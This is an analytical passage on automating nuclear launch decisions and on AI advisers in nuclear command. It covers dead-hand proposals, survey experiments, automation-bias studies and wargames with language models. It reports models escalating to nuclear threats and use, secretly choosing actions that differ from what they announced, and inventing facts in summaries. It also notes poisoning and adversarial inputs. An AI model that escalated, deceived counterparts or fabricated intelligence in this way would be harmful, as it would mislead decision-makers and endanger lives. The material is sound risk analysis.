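O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, assessed each of the Russian weapons. A glide vehicle is harder to track than a ballistic missile, but it is slower over a long distance, so leaders get more time. The nuclear torpedo could threaten ports, but it could not reach Strategic Command's inland headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines could hit Washington with little warning. O'Brien accepted that this was a real problem, but it had existed for decades, and he saw no sign that it had grown since the Cold War.

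He did not discuss the hypersonic cruise missile, which is the hardest case for his argument. At five times the speed of sound, a missile travels a little over 300 miles in six minutes, which is enough to reach Washington from the Atlantic but not nearly enough to reach the silos in Montana. Such an attack would endanger the president much more than the missiles in those silos, so the country would mainly need someone else who could give the order, and that person would not have to give it within six minutes.

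Automation also helps less against stealthy weapons than the proposal implies. Lowther and McGiffin feared these weapons because sensors might not detect them in time. Even a machine that decides in a second must wait for sensors to detect an attack, and if they miss a cruise missile, it has nothing to respond to. Better sensors would help a president as much as a machine.

### Forces that can wait

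Submarines hidden at sea weaken the argument, because they can retaliate hours or days after an attack. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies military innovation, told Field that a country with such secure forces "can probably absorb some of these variations in speed".

Lowther and McGiffin object that relying on a second strike means accepting a first one, in which many Americans would die. But launching on warning would not save most of those people, since it does not stop warheads already in flight, though it might save some if it destroyed weapons the enemy had kept back. Otherwise, the deaths count against a second-strike strategy only if the automated system would prevent the attack more reliably, and Lowther and McGiffin themselves think a robust second-strike force could deter one. Their objection about cost is stronger. They had in mind putting land-based missiles on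 roads and railways, a radical change to a modernisation plan that was already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years. O'Brien relied instead on the submarines that the United States already keeps at sea.

Two former American officials disagree about how long those submarines will stay hidden. Chris McGuire, the former State Department specialist, told Schneider that AI will be able to find a vessel hundreds of feet long from ever fainter signals, and that nobody should count on submarines staying hidden over the next five to ten years. Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control at the National Security Council, did not think the oceans were close to becoming transparent, and expected AI to help hide submarines as well as find them. If McGuire is right, the argument based on submarines will become weaker. McGuire still opposes automating the decision, because it "adds substantial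 risk for minimal benefit".

A submarine that survives an attack also needs an order to launch. American doctrine, as Shanahan describes it, requires nuclear command to be "survivable" and "enduring", and McGuire says the government has planned extensively for the loss of its leaders. Lowther and McGiffin accept that a reduced network, which they call the "thin line", is meant to keep working after an attack, but they doubt the assumptions behind it. If they are right, the remedy is a stronger network. An automated system would need one too, because it would have to send its orders to the forces. O'Brien suggests more mobile command posts, duplicate infrastructure and mid-air refuelling for the president's next aircraft, so it could stay in the air for extra hours.

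He also mentions letters of last resort, the sealed instructions that British submarines carry for a captain to open if the government no longer exists. This form of predelegation covers the case for which Perimeter was built, in which a country's leaders are dead. The captain can listen for days before concluding that this has happened, whereas a machine built for speed has minutes. Predelegation also gives up some negative control, because a captain who can fire without a further order might do so wrongly. But an error would have to last much longer to cause a launch than with an automated system.

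Schwartz and Horowitz reach a similar view in a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026). They think stronger second-strike forces would make states less afraid of decapitation and so less tempted to automate, at least for defence.

### The cost of a false alarm

Lowther and McGiffin compared their system with a program that had mastered the board game Go, though they admitted that their system could not learn from repeated nuclear wars the way the program had learned from repeated games. O'Brien adds that a Go player always knows where the pieces are. In a crisis, an enemy has a strong incentive to feed false data to American sensors, and fighting may knock out the satellites and cables that carry the true data. A machine programmed not to launch when its data are doubtful would often fail to respond in time, but one programmed to act on doubtful data may launch by mistake.

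In 2019, Horowitz objected that engineers would have to train an early-warning program to recognise an attack entirely from simulations, because no country has fired nuclear missiles at another. He considered that risky given the state of the technology at the time. Programs have improved enormously since then, but there are still no real nuclear missile attacks to train them on.

The critics did not estimate how often such a system would launch by mistake. They had little need to, because speed adds little benefit when submarines can survive a first strike, and a single mistaken launch could start the war the system was supposed to prevent.

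### How Lowther and McGiffin answered

Five years later they made a more detailed proposal in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. They said they opposed general AI, meaning a system with broad human-like abilities, and wanted only limited programs for specific tasks, such as judging whether a heat signature came from a missile. Several algorithms of different designs would perform each task, and a person would have to step in if the algorithms disagreed. Both satellites and radars would still have to confirm an attack.

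The president would choose the responses in peacetime, after working through many scenarios with advisers. In manual mode, the system would process the warning data faster and show the president the option closest to his earlier choice. In automatic mode, it would select that option and order the strike itself. During a crisis, the president could switch the system to automatic mode and tell the enemy he had done so.

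Requiring the algorithms to agree guards against mistakes that only one of them makes. It would not have helped against the simulated attack of November 1979, because every algorithm could have read the data correctly and still reported an attack. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that some of the risks are inherent in machine learning. Programs trained on the same simulations could well share the same blind spots. Requiring agreement could also slow the system down, since the algorithms would be most likely to disagree about unfamiliar weapons, which were largely why Lowther and McGiffin wanted automation.

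They note that about three dozen accidents with American nuclear weapons since 1950 produced no nuclear explosion, thanks to redundant safety features. Those features stop a bomb from exploding when it is dropped or burned, but they do not protect against a valid order based on a false warning.

The proposal's best argument is that presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises and would face the decision for the first time during an attack. Working through scenarios beforehand would surely help, but a president could do that without automation and draw on the preparation in manual mode. The only added benefits of automatic mode are that it saves the few minutes the president would spend deciding and still works if he is dead. But the machine must match every warning, including a false one like that caused by a falling rocket body in October 1979, to the nearest scenario on its list.

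### A Russian threat over Estonia

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more persuasive. They asked British citizens and members of Parliament (MPs) to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a fellow member of the NATO alliance, in 2030. In the scenario, President Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, people control the launch. In the other, Putin announces that AI will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect such an attack, and British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the system is on.

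They ran the experiment three times and registered their predictions in advance. In September 2023, 800 members of the public each read one version. In February 2024, about 1,060 others each read one version with milder wording, which no longer said whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. In October 2024, 117 MPs read both milder versions in random order.

In the first survey, the average estimate of the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO intervened was 12.3 percentage points higher for the automated threat. The share of people strongly opposed to intervening rose from 10.9 to 20 per cent. In the second, the automated threat was again more believable, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant. Schwartz and Horowitz say in their August 2026 article that the public was "over 13 percentage points" more likely to expect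 nuclear use. That number may come from the second survey, since they mention over 1,000 citizens. The main text of their paper gives a figure of over 13 points only for the fear that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake.

The MPs responded differently. An earlier version of the paper, *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), gives their average answers, including those to a vaguer warning that did not mention nuclear weapons.

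| MPs' average answers | Vague warning | Nuclear threat, not automated | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO intervenes | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to intervening, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of mistaken nuclear use if NATO holds back | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support intervening when the threat was automated, a net shift of ten or eleven people out of 117. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in fifty trials (p ≈ 0.02). The MPs did not find the automated threat noticeably more believable. Most of the rise in their estimate of the likelihood of nuclear use came from making the threat explicit, which a leader can do without building an automated system.

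These results fit poorly with the theory that people back down because they believe the threat. Automation changed MPs' willingness to back down but not their belief in the threat. In the second public survey, it changed belief but had no clear effect on willingness. Both changed in the first survey, but belief accounted for only a little over a quarter of the effect on willingness.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when the threat involved a computer, which nobody can bargain with, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or perhaps MPs thought an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters. Both explanations are plausible, and the survey cannot separate them. Reading the two versions one after the other may also have made MPs give the difference more weight than they would in a real crisis, although Schwartz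 and Horowitz cite research finding that such designs rarely distort results.

The experiment is decent evidence that automation can add some pressure. In their August 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz call the changes "meaningful but modest", and many respondents did not change their views at all. Britain's own nuclear-armed submarines did not cancel the effect, so forces that can survive a first strike seem a better answer to the fear of decapitation than to this kind of blackmail.

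### Bluffing and proof

In the scenario, intelligence agencies had confirmed that the machine was real, so respondents had no reason to doubt it. A real government would have to judge this for itself. Because leaders dislike giving up control, the government might reasonably suspect that Putin had kept the decision to launch for himself.

An adversary would also have reason to suspect a bluff. If an automated threat works better than an ordinary one, a state can gain the advantage by claiming to have a machine and avoid the danger by not building it. Schwartz and Horowitz recognise this problem but doubt that any state would prove its claim by sharing its source code, which might show an enemy how to defeat the system. They favour a treaty against automated launch, although it would be hard to verify for the same reason.

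They list several things that could make the claim more believable. A leader could demonstrate the system or stake his reputation on a public announcement, and spies might confirm it. A desperate leader, or an autocrat known to distrust his officers, would also be easier to believe. But the commitment depends on the machine being on and on nobody having kept a way to switch it off, and a demonstration shows only that the machine can launch a missile.

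Schwartz and Horowitz reply that the target does not have to be certain. In the hypothetical example above, one extra percentage point of risk cancels the gain from intervening, so a government that thought there was a one in ten chance that the machine was real might already hold back. This helps a state that is bluffing as much as one that has built the machine. It is also dangerous for the target, because a government that has seen through several bluffs may ignore a real machine.

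### Why the same switch cannot serve only for errors

A false alarm is harmless if somebody can stop the launch. A leader might therefore want a machine that he can stop when the attack is not real but cannot stop when he loses his nerve. An ordinary switch would work in both cases. If Putin can cancel a launch by declaring the warning false, he can also cancel it when NATO aircraft really are attacking and he would rather not start a nuclear war. NATO can work this out too, so the switch that protects against false alarms also makes the threat less credible.

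In the later surveys, Schwartz and Horowitz dropped the statement that a computer would make the final decision, partly because a real system might well include an override. The public still found the automated threat more believable, so people may believe such a threat even if they think a launch could be called off. However, respondents were not told that an override existed, and a leader who revealed one might get a weaker response.

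Designers could avoid part of the dilemma by making the machine wait for nuclear explosions. It would then not need a switch to guard against false missile warnings, and the threat to retaliate would be just as firm. But Lowther and McGiffin wanted to be able to launch before impact. The machine in the Estonian scenario would need even less evidence, because it would respond to conventional missiles and aircraft. If it mistook an aircraft for a missile, as the Patriot and Aegis crews did, it would start a nuclear war even if NATO had stayed out of Estonia.

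Schwartz and Horowitz point out that fear of such accidents might help the state making the threat by frightening its opponent into backing down. But backing down is worthwhile only if it makes a strike less likely. On the MPs' average figures, intervening raised the risk of a strike by 12.2 percentage points when people controlled the launch (from 26.3% to 38.5%) and by 10.9 points when a machine did (from 28.2% to 39.1%). In the first public survey, automation raised the expected chance of a strike by about as much whether or not NATO intervened. By these figures, automation gave neither group a stronger reason to hold back.

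The calculation leaves out the possibility that Putin might switch the machine off if backing down ended the crisis, which would also end the risk of an accident. The respondents may have had this in mind. It gives a frightened government a good reason to back down quickly, but only if the government trusts Putin to switch the machine off.

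## AI as adviser: how its errors reach human decisions

No government has said that it built the system Lowther and McGiffin proposed. AI can still affect a nuclear decision by sorting sensor data, summarising intelligence or suggesting options, while a president gives the order. How much this human check helps to prevent a launch based on an AI error depends on how the error looks to the people who receive it and how readily they accept bad advice.

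### What militaries use, test and expect

The best public evidence on AI as a military adviser comes from conventional war. The American military's Maven Smart System combines sensor data and uses machine learning to identify targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that American units using Maven needed 20 people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. During the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

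Much less is public about nuclear forces. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told senators that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making", with humans keeping authority. Six months later Shanahan, who once directed the project that produced Maven, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or its formal procedures for nuclear decisions. The two statements are consistent if Cotton meant planning and analysis outside those procedures, but it is unclear from the quoted remark whether he did. Shanahan thought it almost certain that AI would enter neighbouring systems, such as surveillance sensors and conventional command networks.

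American federal agencies were by then testing generative AI, programs that produce text or images on request. Some agencies had approved versions adapted for government work. Shanahan expected wider adoption and worried that text from such a program could end up in a nuclear assessment without anyone saying where it came from.

Other uses are still forecasts. Shanahan expects militaries to adopt AI agents, which carry out tasks across computer networks with little supervision. McGuire and Vaddi disagree about whether AI will find hidden submarines. The Chinese interest in AI that can sort real alarms from false ones is also some way from a working system. Governments keep most of this secret, so the lack of public evidence that AI is used in nuclear warning is only weak evidence that it isn't.

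### One error on its way to a president

Suppose Russia launches a new type of space rocket during a crisis, and the advance notice gets lost, as Norway's notice to Russia did in 1995. An American satellite detects the exhaust, and a program trained on simulated launches must classify the signal as one of the types it knows. It labels the rocket an intercontinental missile with a score of 0.9. Because real attacks are so rare, that score does not mean there is a 90% chance that one is under way.

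A language model, a program that generates text, then drafts a summary for the officers on the threat conference. The summary describes a probable missile launch, detected with high confidence. This is a fair account of the score, but the officers cannot tell from it that the training data contained no rocket of this type.

A planning program starts from the summary and lists three strikes suited to a Russian attack. The list doesn't include waiting for the radars because nobody asked the program about that option. When the president joins the call, with perhaps eight minutes left, the discussion is about which strike to order.

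By now the president has a classification, a summary and a list of options that seem to agree, but all three rest on one satellite observation. On the Vincennes, a petty officer's mistaken report similarly gained credibility as it passed up the chain of command.

People could stop the error at any stage. A warning officer might notice that only one rocket has taken off, and an adviser could add waiting back to the list of options. Radar might soon show that the rocket is heading into orbit. But each check takes time, and somebody has to doubt programs that have usually been right.

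### How learned models go wrong

Engineers train a learned model on examples with the right answers attached, rather than writing its rules themselves. A training procedure adjusts the model's numerical settings, often millions or billions of them, until its answers match those in the examples. The model tends to do well on cases that resemble the examples. On an unfamiliar case, it may still give a definite answer with a high confidence score, because ordinary training does not require it to detect that the case is new.

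Older software also fails on unfamiliar inputs, as in the Soviet false alarm of 1983, but engineers could find the cause and add a filter. In a learned model, the cause of a mistake is spread across the model's parameters. Engineers can retrain the model on the case it got wrong, but it is harder to know what else the retraining has changed or which other cases would produce the same mistake.

An adversary can also look for inputs that the model gets wrong. Small changes to an image can make a program misclassify it without looking odd to a person, and someone with access to the training data could plant misleading examples. Shanahan also lists faked recordings of leaders and disinformation designed to distort the signs that analysts watch for before a war.

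A state would rarely want a nuclear-armed enemy to believe it is under attack. It has more reason to hide a real attack, or to make its forces look stronger or better prepared than they are. Deception therefore seems more likely to cause a missed warning, or a mistaken view of the enemy's intentions, than a false report of incoming missiles. However, a third party that wants two other states to fight would have reason to fake an attack.

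Language models can also write false statements as fluently as true ones. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) gives the example of a model that cites a nonexistent article and credits it to a real author. A model writing an intelligence summary might invent a troop movement in the same way. In June 1980, officers became suspicious because the missile counts were odd and conflicting. A false sentence in a well-written summary looks no odder than a true one, and command posts using the same model on the same data might all receive it, leaving no conflict to notice.

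### Shanahan's argument and the hope of more time

At an event in September 2026, Shanahan argued that the most serious risks may come from AI that speeds up decisions, acts on people's behalf and ends up "shaping what commanders believe to be true" (*Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, 2026). Most public debate concerns whether a machine should ever be able to launch nuclear weapons.

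Shanahan made a fuller case the year before, starting with the many routes by which AI errors can reach nuclear decisions. These decisions draw on intelligence, conventional sensors and ordinary computer networks as well as NC3, and an error in one model can become the input of the next. A leader may not know that AI contributed to the information. Shanahan considers it relatively easy, by contrast, to forbid giving AI launch authority, because that is a single function whose danger everyone understands. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and to study the indirect effects before a crisis, because there may be no time to ask during one.

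He does not estimate either risk or cite a case in which AI advice nearly led to a nuclear strike. His argument also depends partly on how many systems will use AI. Indirect routes may cause more of the total danger because states are adopting AI there and say they will not automate launch. But an error that reaches a direct trigger could be at least as harmful, because no human would be there to resist it.

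The main argument for using AI in early warning is that better detection would give leaders more time. Shanahan accepts that AI could improve it and track an adversary's forces more consistently. A program that recognised a space launch or a burning gas field within seconds could end a false alarm before anyone called the president.

It is less clear how many minutes AI could save in a real attack. Software cannot make a ground radar see over the horizon, so if leaders wait for radar confirmation, AI could save time only in the roughly eight minutes between that confirmation and the last useful moment for a decision, by shortening the conference and briefing. AI could help more if it made satellite data so reliable that leaders no longer needed the radars, but they would then lose the independent check.

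Commanders may also use the time they save to act sooner. According to Kahn and colleagues, faster targeting helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short period in the war against Iran. This is only suggestive, because attacking is a different task from judging a warning. But Cotton also spoke of accelerating decisions, and Shanahan thinks the risks of much faster nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

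The hope that AI will give leaders more time is most convincing for tools that rule out harmless events, because leaders then have no decision to make. It is least convincing for tools that rank possible strikes, because these save time only after someone has accepted that the attack is real.

### How readily people follow bad advice

Horowitz and Kahn tested how much 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain relied on AI. Each person used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to decide.

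After giving a first answer, most participants received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate was about 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge of AI and experience using it, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

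The pattern is plausible, but the measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants got only 53 per cent of the practice rounds correct, barely better than guessing between two answers, so taking advice was sensible for many of them. The study is therefore better evidence of who takes a machine's advice than of who relies on it too much.

Kahn and colleagues looked at good and bad advice separately. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. They used only the easier rounds for the comparison, in which a careful participant could check the advice against the picture.

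| Measure | Matched public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed to a wrong AI answer, out of easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong, adjusted estimate | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not change to a right AI answer, out of easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The third row differs from the second mainly because it leaves out the rounds in which the AI was right, and it is the more useful figure here. When the AI was wrong, it misled about one in twelve cadets and nearly one in five young civilians. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores, age, sex and views of AI.

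Kahn and colleagues read the last row as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. That seems doubtful, because many of the people counted in that row had presumably given the right answer already. The AI was right in about half the rounds, so the row's 45 per cent of all rounds means that people kept their first answer about nine times in ten when the advice was correct. Kahn and colleagues also say that the crew of the Vincennes showed aversion by rejecting a correct identification from Aegis, but the Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had left the identification to the crew.

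The cadets' encouraging result may be due to their training. It may also be due to West Point's selection of students, or to the spread of AI tools between 2022, when the civilians took the survey, and 2025, when the cadets did. Nobody in the experiment was afraid of dying, and the study could not test errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine raised no alert.

Two findings are less comforting for nuclear warning. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, and any program in a nuclear command post would be described that way. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

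In 1979 and 1980, American warning officers routinely held conferences about harmless signals, which gave them plenty of practice at doubting warnings. An AI filter that removed most such signals would save officers work, but it would also give them less practice at doubting and more reason to believe the signals that remained.

### Language models in simulated crises

An adviser may also be wrong about what to do after an accurate warning. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested this by putting language models in charge of invented nations in wargames. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) lists the models as early versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and Meta's Llama-2 Chat. These models are now several generations old. Most of them escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern. Some entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in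 the use of nuclear weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set up longer contests between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led one of two nuclear-armed states in crises over issues such as alliances, scarce resources or regime survival. On every turn, it assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident.

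The models played 21 games. Each model played six against each rival and one against itself, in which it led both states, so it led a state 14 times. The table converts Payne's percentages into counts.

| Model | Nuclear signalling or higher | Tactical nuclear level or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 of 14 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
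| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because a simulated accident made an already extreme choice more severe. Gemini reached it once, by deliberate choice. No model used any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

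News reports widely repeated the figure of 95 per cent but used it for different measures. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to nuclear threats in the headline and to tactical nuclear use in a quotation from Payne. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reports that at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of 21 games. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives about 75 per cent for tactical use.

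Both sides made nuclear signals in 20 of the 21 games, and at least one side reached the tactical level in 20 of the 21, so Payne's paper gives 95 per cent for both. The lower figure probably comes from counting players instead of games, since 32 of the 42 players, or 76 per cent, reached the tactical level.

The share of games in which a model deliberately used a nuclear weapon could be lower than the 95 per cent reported for "tactical use", though it was clearly high. That figure includes every action at or above tactical use on Payne's scale, and two of the higher steps are a strategic nuclear threat and a final nuclear warning. A player that went straight to a threat would therefore be counted even if it never detonated a weapon. Claude described one such threat as "staying below actual nuclear use". Some players may also have reached that level by accident.

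The rules encouraged escalation, because territory moved towards whichever side escalated further and a large enough gain won the game. The models also received descriptions of their leaders, one of whom was an ambitious gambler. Payne fairly argues that the models' behaviour differed too much under identical rules for the set-up to explain everything, but the rules could still have made all of them more violent.

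His finding about deadlines is perhaps more relevant to an AI adviser. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with one. These numbers are small, and because only particular scenarios had deadlines, other features of those scenarios could explain part of the difference. But a warning of incoming missiles also imposes a deadline, and officials who had tested such a model only in exercises without time pressure would have had little reason to expect its behavior to change.

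### The benchmark of August 2026

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, came closer to asking models for advice. Two specialists in international security wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models from American and Chinese developers recommended an action from a fixed list. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers varied which country the model advised and sometimes added sentences about a threat to that country's survival and a possible nuclear strike. They asked each question five times with the options shuffled, collecting about 380,000 answers in all.

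Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8 per cent of answers for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so a newer version cannot explain its different results. They differ partly because Payne's players had many chances to escalate. If each decision were independent and carried a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, a model would choose it at least once in about 28 per cent of games lasting 16 turns, the average length (1 − 0.98¹⁶). But GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 64 per cent of its appearances. The scoring, the opponents and the deadlines probably account for much of the remaining difference.

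The more worrying result is that the models often changed their answers between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent (42 per cent for DeepSeek), the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would see one confident recommendation, with no sign that asking again might produce the opposite.

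The average share of nuclear options also depended on which country the model advised. It was 31 per cent for North Korea and about 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues rightly decline to call this bias, since the two countries have different forces and policies. Adding the sentences about survival and a strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the share for three of the eight models, by at most 8.3 percentage points.

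### What a game can reveal about an adviser

People who play a nuclear wargame know that nobody will die, so they may be bolder than they would be in office. This objection to wargame evidence applies a little differently to a language model, which would receive text in both a game and a real crisis. If its answers change from one run to the next, or when somebody mentions a deadline, there is no obvious reason why real stakes would make them consistent. A military that wanted to use the model as an adviser would have to show that it had fixed this inconsistency.

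The rates of nuclear use apply much less well to AI advisers. Payne told his models to act as leaders in a contest, whereas an official would ask for an assessment and supply real documents. A military version would also have its own instructions and training. Jensen and colleagues warn that any such system needs separate testing.

Neither study compared the models with people, so neither can show that an AI adviser would be more aggressive than a human one. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in a US-China wargame that had no nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues summarise the results as showing that the models could be more aggressive than national-security experts and that their answers shifted when the scenario changed.

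The simulations also leave out the decision that mattered most in the false alarms, which was whether a reported missile existed. Payne's models received an accurate record of their opponent's earlier moves, though it did not show whether a move was an accident. The benchmark did not let a model ask for more information. People in the aircraft experiments did have to judge whether a machine was right about a picture, but they could check the picture themselves.

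A closer test would give warning officers a false alarm, showing some an AI summary and others only the sensor data, and count how many in each group recommended a launch. Even in this test, the officers would know it was an exercise. Jensen and colleagues call for research on people and models working together, but not for this experiment.

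## Government commitments to human control of nuclear use

Most governments with nuclear weapons have promised that a person will decide whether to use them, but few have promised anything about the advice that person receives, which AI is likely to affect first.

In January 2021, an American commission on AI and national security recommended that the main powers affirm that only humans can authorise nuclear use. China, France, India, Pakistan, Russia, Britain and the United States have since made such statements. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects them and includes none from Israel or North Korea.

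### What the governments promised

| Text | Key words | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| American, British and French paper, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Information and execution |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Execution |
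| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Weapons in general |
| American report, May 2026 | "a human 'in the loop' for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Information and execution |
| Russian report, 2026 (unofficial translation) | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | Nuclear weapons in general |

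The United States, Britain and France submitted the 2022 paper to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. Their promise is the broadest of the six because "informing" a decision includes warning and intelligence work. But its scope depends on what counts as "critical", and a government could classify a program that filters satellite data as either critical or routine.

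In its report to the 2026 review conference, the Trump administration promises a human in the loop "in all cases" but drops the older phrase "all actions critical to". The older wording requires a person at every critical step, while one person somewhere in the process might satisfy the new wording. The change may have been only editorial, but it gives a future government more room to automate some of those steps.

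In section 1638, Congress made it American policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of positive human action. A positive action is a deliberate one, such as a missile crew's part in a launch. If an AI error led the president to order a strike and crews carried it out, their actions would still satisfy the principle.

The Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government can easily disown it, because the White House published the wording and an official Chinese summary echoed it, according to BusinessLive's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). In its white paper, China wrote more loosely that humans must take "ultimate responsibility" and that human control should prevent "unauthorized actions". A leader who armed an automated system could meet both conditions, having authorised what it did and accepting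 responsibility for the result.

Russia's report adds that the highest military and political leaders exercise "strict oversight". In December 2024, Russia had opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define them. That objection is fair, but it applies equally to the term "decisive role", which Russia itself uses.

### Resolution 80/23

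On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. Austria, Mexico and four other states had proposed it. In the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the members agreed to four things:

1. They demanded that "human control and oversight is maintained" over NC3 systems, including those that use AI, until all nuclear weapons are gone.
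2. They urged nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines under which such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. These states should also voluntarily tell relevant forums how they ensure this, "without prejudice to national security".
3. They called for common understandings and confidence-building measures.
4. They put the subject on the agenda for the following year.

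Resolutions of this kind do not bind member states, despite the word "demanded". "Nuclear-weapon states" usually means the five states the NPT recognises, so the second point may not apply to India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan.

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the votes against came from Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic and six of the nine nuclear-armed states: North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, notes that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained, and presumably India and Pakistan did too.

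It seems odd that Britain, France and the United States rejected a demand close to their own 2022 promise. The best-documented American objection concerned a companion resolution on military AI in general, which the American delegation said risked "creating a global governance regime". *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States had supported a similar text a year earlier. The same objection would apply to the nuclear resolution, but the delegation did not raise it there. The Russian outlet Pravda.Ru, a weak source, reports that nuclear-armed states complained that vague language could restrict military development.

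Another possible reason is that the text demands human control of whole systems, which might include the software that already turns satellite signals into alerts without waiting for a person. This breadth probably mattered less to Britain and France, since they had already promised human control over "informing" actions. They may have objected more to publishing their doctrine and reporting on it to other states. Neither country opposed or abstained on the companion resolution, so they do not seem to mind the UN discussing military AI.

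RSIS credits the resolution with creating a place for continued talks. When the subject came up again in October 2026, India's delegate told the Assembly's disarmament committee that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026). The NPT conference in May had ended without consensus, so the American and Russian reports remain separate national statements.

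### The summits of November 2026 and after

Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. In their joint declaration they repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The full text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. Pravda.Ru had relayed a newspaper report that the three countries were seeking an agreement on human control. If that report was correct, they either failed to reach an agreement or left it out of the declaration.

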